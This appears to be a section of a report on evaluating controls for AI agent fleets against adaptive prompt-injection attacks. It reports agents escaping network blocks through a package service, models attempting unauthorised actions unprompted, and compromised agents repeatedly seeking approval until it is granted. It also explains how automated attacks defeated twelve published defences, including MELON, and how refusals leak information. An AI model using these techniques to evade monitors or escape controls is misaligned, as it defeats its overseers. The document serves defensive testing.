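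A denial can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent tries a protected action, learns something from the refusal and passes it on through a permitted call. For example, if a broker refuses to open a customer's file only when the file exists, a refusal confirms that the person is a customer. The assessor should check what an agent could learn from the broker's error messages.

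### Five axes, with a test for each

Matsuoka would judge any control on five axes. An assessor could apply them to the company in the running example like this.

| Axis | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive security | Show testers the broker's rules and let them revise their attack after every refusal | Any forbidden effect |
| Usefulness | Run ordinary tasks with the controls on and off, without attacks | Completion falls by more than a limit set beforehand |
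| Complete mediation | Use a script to attempt one forbidden deletion through every tool, shell, connector and hook | The deletion succeeds by any path |
| Persistence | Plant a harmless marker rule in memory, clean it out, then restart agents, synchronise them and restore a backup | A later session acts on the marker |
| Recoverability | Let a script with the agents' credentials destroy a full copy of the system | Data is missing after the restore, or the marker is back |

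The mediation and recovery tests use scripts because a model might refuse or make a mistake, while a script attempts the forbidden action every time. The assessor should look for the effect in the protected system's own records. Zhang and colleagues, who built AGATE, point out that a call the harness checks can start processes or remote services whose effects the harness can't observe. The persistence test should include a machine that was switched off during the clean-up, because such a machine brought the deletion rule back into the company's rebuilt memory.

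Security tests should also measure usefulness, because people switch off controls that block their work. Hegelich and colleagues used a second language model to judge each tool call. It blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 percent of legitimate programming calls, which makes it useless in practice.

Aljumaily and colleagues decided in advance to accept a drop in task completion of at most ten percentage points. With the larger model, the strictest broker left completion unchanged at 99 percent. With the smaller model, completion rose from 50 to 71 percent, because that model often attempted unauthorised actions even without an attacker, and the broker stopped them. When they added text marking and a detector, the smaller model completed 44 percent of tasks, and the test was too small to rule out a drop of more than ten points.

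Matsuoka also wants detectors' false-alarm rates to account for how rare attacks are. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches it but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches.

### Twelve defences that failed

The most important evidence on adaptive attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

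| Approach | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 76 to 95% |

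In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended system and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, the program was a language model trained on its scores by reinforcement learning. Another used evolutionary search to produce new texts from the most successful earlier ones. When the target was a detector, the attack also received the detector's confidence score, which showed whether a rewording had helped.

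An attacker who knows how MELON works can get around it. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from injected text. Nasr and colleagues ran a search for injected texts that would get past MELON, and it succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defence. When they added a description of MELON, the search found texts that did not trigger the malicious tool calls in the second run, and success rose to 95 percent.

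AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, and the adaptive search raised that to 96 percent. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the same family of injection-resistant models, so the low attack success rate they measured without Progent is probably weak evidence of how well those models would resist a determined attacker.

More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. On a set of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the people collectively succeeded in all of them, so an automated test alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and used different benchmarks for different defences, so we can't use their percentages to rank the defences or predict how often ordinary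 criminals would succeed.

### Whether fixed rules hold up better

Each of the 12 defenses depends at some point on how a model or trained classifier responds to text, and an attacker can search for text that produces the wrong response. None of them is a broker with fixed rules. A broker that compares a payee with a list doesn't interpret the email, so the 90 percent figures don't apply to it. But they don't show that brokers are safe, either. An attacker will look for a tool-call argument that the broker's rules handle incorrectly, or a path that they don't cover.

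Aljumaily and colleagues tested this with 33 working variants of forbidden calls, such as an email with an extra recipient or a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. They also ran the broker's real code against a simulated, fully compromised agent, which always obeys the attacker and tries every variant.

| Defence | Variants let through | Compromised agent did something unauthorised | Did something severe |
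|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings, marked text and a detector | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 | 92% | 62% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 of 33 | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 of 33 | 23% | 0% |

The simple and hardened checks performed the same against attackers who never varied their arguments, so a test with fixed attacks would have shown no difference between them.

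The last row is a best case. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest broker scored well partly because it used the same list of authorised actions as the program that judged the results. A real owner will forget some rules. When each rule had an 80 percent chance of being included, the average harm from a compromised agent rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

Human approval needs an adaptive test as well, because an agent can keep asking. In a simulation with human reviewers and no broker, a compromised agent eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Automatically refusing everything after the first request reduced this to 17.3 percent of runs. The simulation assumed the reviewers' error rates, but any reviewer who occasionally makes mistakes would have the same problem.

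Other adaptive tests from 2026 are encouraging, though limited:

- *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attack success against Progent was 4.2 percent before the attack adapted and 2.6 percent afterwards, with a sample size of three. A stronger attack should do at least as well as a weaker one, so the fall suggests noise or a poor attack. The paper leaves CaMeL and stronger attacks to future work.
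- *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful adaptive attacks on its own system when the policy was already in place. When a language model chose the policy, attackers got through in about 10 percent of banking scenarios and none of the others.
- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked the secrets in its prompt. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A fixed set of secrets is probably much easier to filter than a customer list that the model can paraphrase.

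*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports a contrary result for agents that work through a shell. It adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to these agents. In nine of ten comparisons, attack success was statistically indistinguishable from attack success with no defence, and only a defence inside the model made a measurable difference. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely explanation is that one shell command can do almost anything, so a rule about commands has little structure to check. An owner should therefore test the installed broker rather than rely on published results for the design it is based on.

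Together, these tests support fixed rules over defences that depend on the model, but none of them tested a broker against attacks as demanding as those Nasr and colleagues ran with hundreds of human testers.

### What no failures in 12 trials can prove

The harness with graded labels that Hegelich and colleagues built stopped all 12 of its multi-step attacks. Let p be the true rate at which such a system fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 12 is (1 − p)¹². The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance drops to 2.5 percent:

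(1 − p)¹² = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.26

A system that fails about one time in four could therefore still get a perfect score. The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of trials.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 12 | 26% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 368 | 1% |
| 15,000 | 0.025% |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports no successful attacks in five trials of its information-flow rules, but five trials are almost no evidence about the failure rate. The 15,000 attacks on the output filter are much better evidence. However, the attacking program learned from its earlier attempts, so the trials weren't independent and the 0.025 percent bound on the filter's failure rate is too optimistic.

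Even a large test can't show how often a real attacker will succeed, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. An attacker who finds one that works will use it every time. Attacks that the developers used to improve their rules shouldn't count towards the total, since blocking them shows only that the repairs worked.

The argument for why a fixed rule holds often matters more than the number of trials. If the agents' account has no permission to delete backups, checking that permission is better evidence than watching 12 agents fail to delete one. Trials are still necessary to find an account or path that everyone overlooked.

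### When two controls fail together

Matsuoka's hardened fleet has at least two external controls on every route. Suppose each fails 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent of cases. Now suppose a fifth of each control's failures come from a shared cause, such as one administrator account that can change both the broker's rules and the backup settings. The shared cause occurs in 1 percent of cases and disables both controls. Each also fails separately in about 4 percent of cases, so the total is about

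0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116

or 1.2 percent, more than four times as high. Adding a third control under the same account would reduce this only to about 1.0 percent. Giving the two existing controls separate administrators would bring it back down to 0.25 percent, provided each still failed 5 percent of the time. A thief who steals the shared account makes the outlook worse still, because he can switch off both controls whenever he likes.

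Some dependencies between controls are harder to notice than a shared account. In one of Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, a person reviewed the most dangerous actions, and also milder ones if the session had read untrusted text. Raising the general threshold for review reduced the reviewers' work and seemed to make no difference to security, but it made the human check depend on the tracking of untrusted text. When that tracking failed completely, a compromised agent carried out severe actions in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent under the old threshold.

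An assessor can look for such dependencies by listing the accounts, keys, machines and suppliers behind each control. Anything listed under more than one control could cause those controls to fail together. The assessor can then disable it in a test copy of the system and see which controls stop working.

### Making one cut absolute

Matsuoka proposes making one cut absolute and seeing whether an adaptive model can rebuild the missing power from its remaining tools, but he hasn't run this test. He suggests trying it by removing egress, removing writable targets, making startup files unchangeable, or protecting a backup independently.

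For egress, the company could do it in five steps.

1. Build a copy of the fleet with fake customer data and fake passwords. Put it inside a second barrier that isn't part of the test, so that a successful escape doesn't become a real incident.
2. Leave a path open to a receiver inside the second barrier, and ask an agent to send a marked record there. If the agent can't do this with the path open, its later failure would prove nothing about the cut.
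3. Close the path but leave every other tool in place. Give the agent the same goal and a description of the controls.
4. Allow many attempts, and let human testers revise the agent's instructions between them.
5. Check whether the record reached the receiver, whatever the agent claims. Stop the test if anything reaches the second barrier.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accidental and uncontrolled version of this test. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct connections to the internet, but they regained access through the package service. Matsuoka could reply that egress was never fully cut, since the service had a connection.

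That reply is correct, but it exposes a difficulty with his claim that complete external cuts prevent the disaster. After any escape, somebody can point to the gap and say the cut wasn't complete. The assessor should therefore write down before the test exactly what the cut covers and how to verify it. If the agent gets out after the cut has passed that verification, the design has failed, even if the cause was one forgotten service.

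If the record never arrives, the result applies only to the model and tools tested. A new connector could add a capability the attack lacked, so the company should repeat the test after adding tools or switching to a more capable model.

### Evidence to ask for

An assessor should ask the owner for:

- a list of every path by which an agent can cause an effect, and a recent comparison of the broker's log with the protected systems' own records;
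- attack results for each task, with the model's proposals, the broker's denials and the actual effects counted separately;
- the number of attacks, the confidence bound, and how many of the attacks the developers had never seen;
- who carried out the attacks, what they knew about the design, and whether they could revise their attempts;
- completion rates for ordinary work with the controls on and off, and the number of approvals each person handles in a day;
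- a clean-up test that included restarts, synchronisation, a restored backup and a machine that had been offline;
- a timed restore after a script used the agents' own credentials to destroy a test copy;
- the accounts, keys, machines and suppliers that any two controls share;
- the settings on the live system, since none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations had switched on the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm;
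- the result of at least one attempt to get around an absolute cut.
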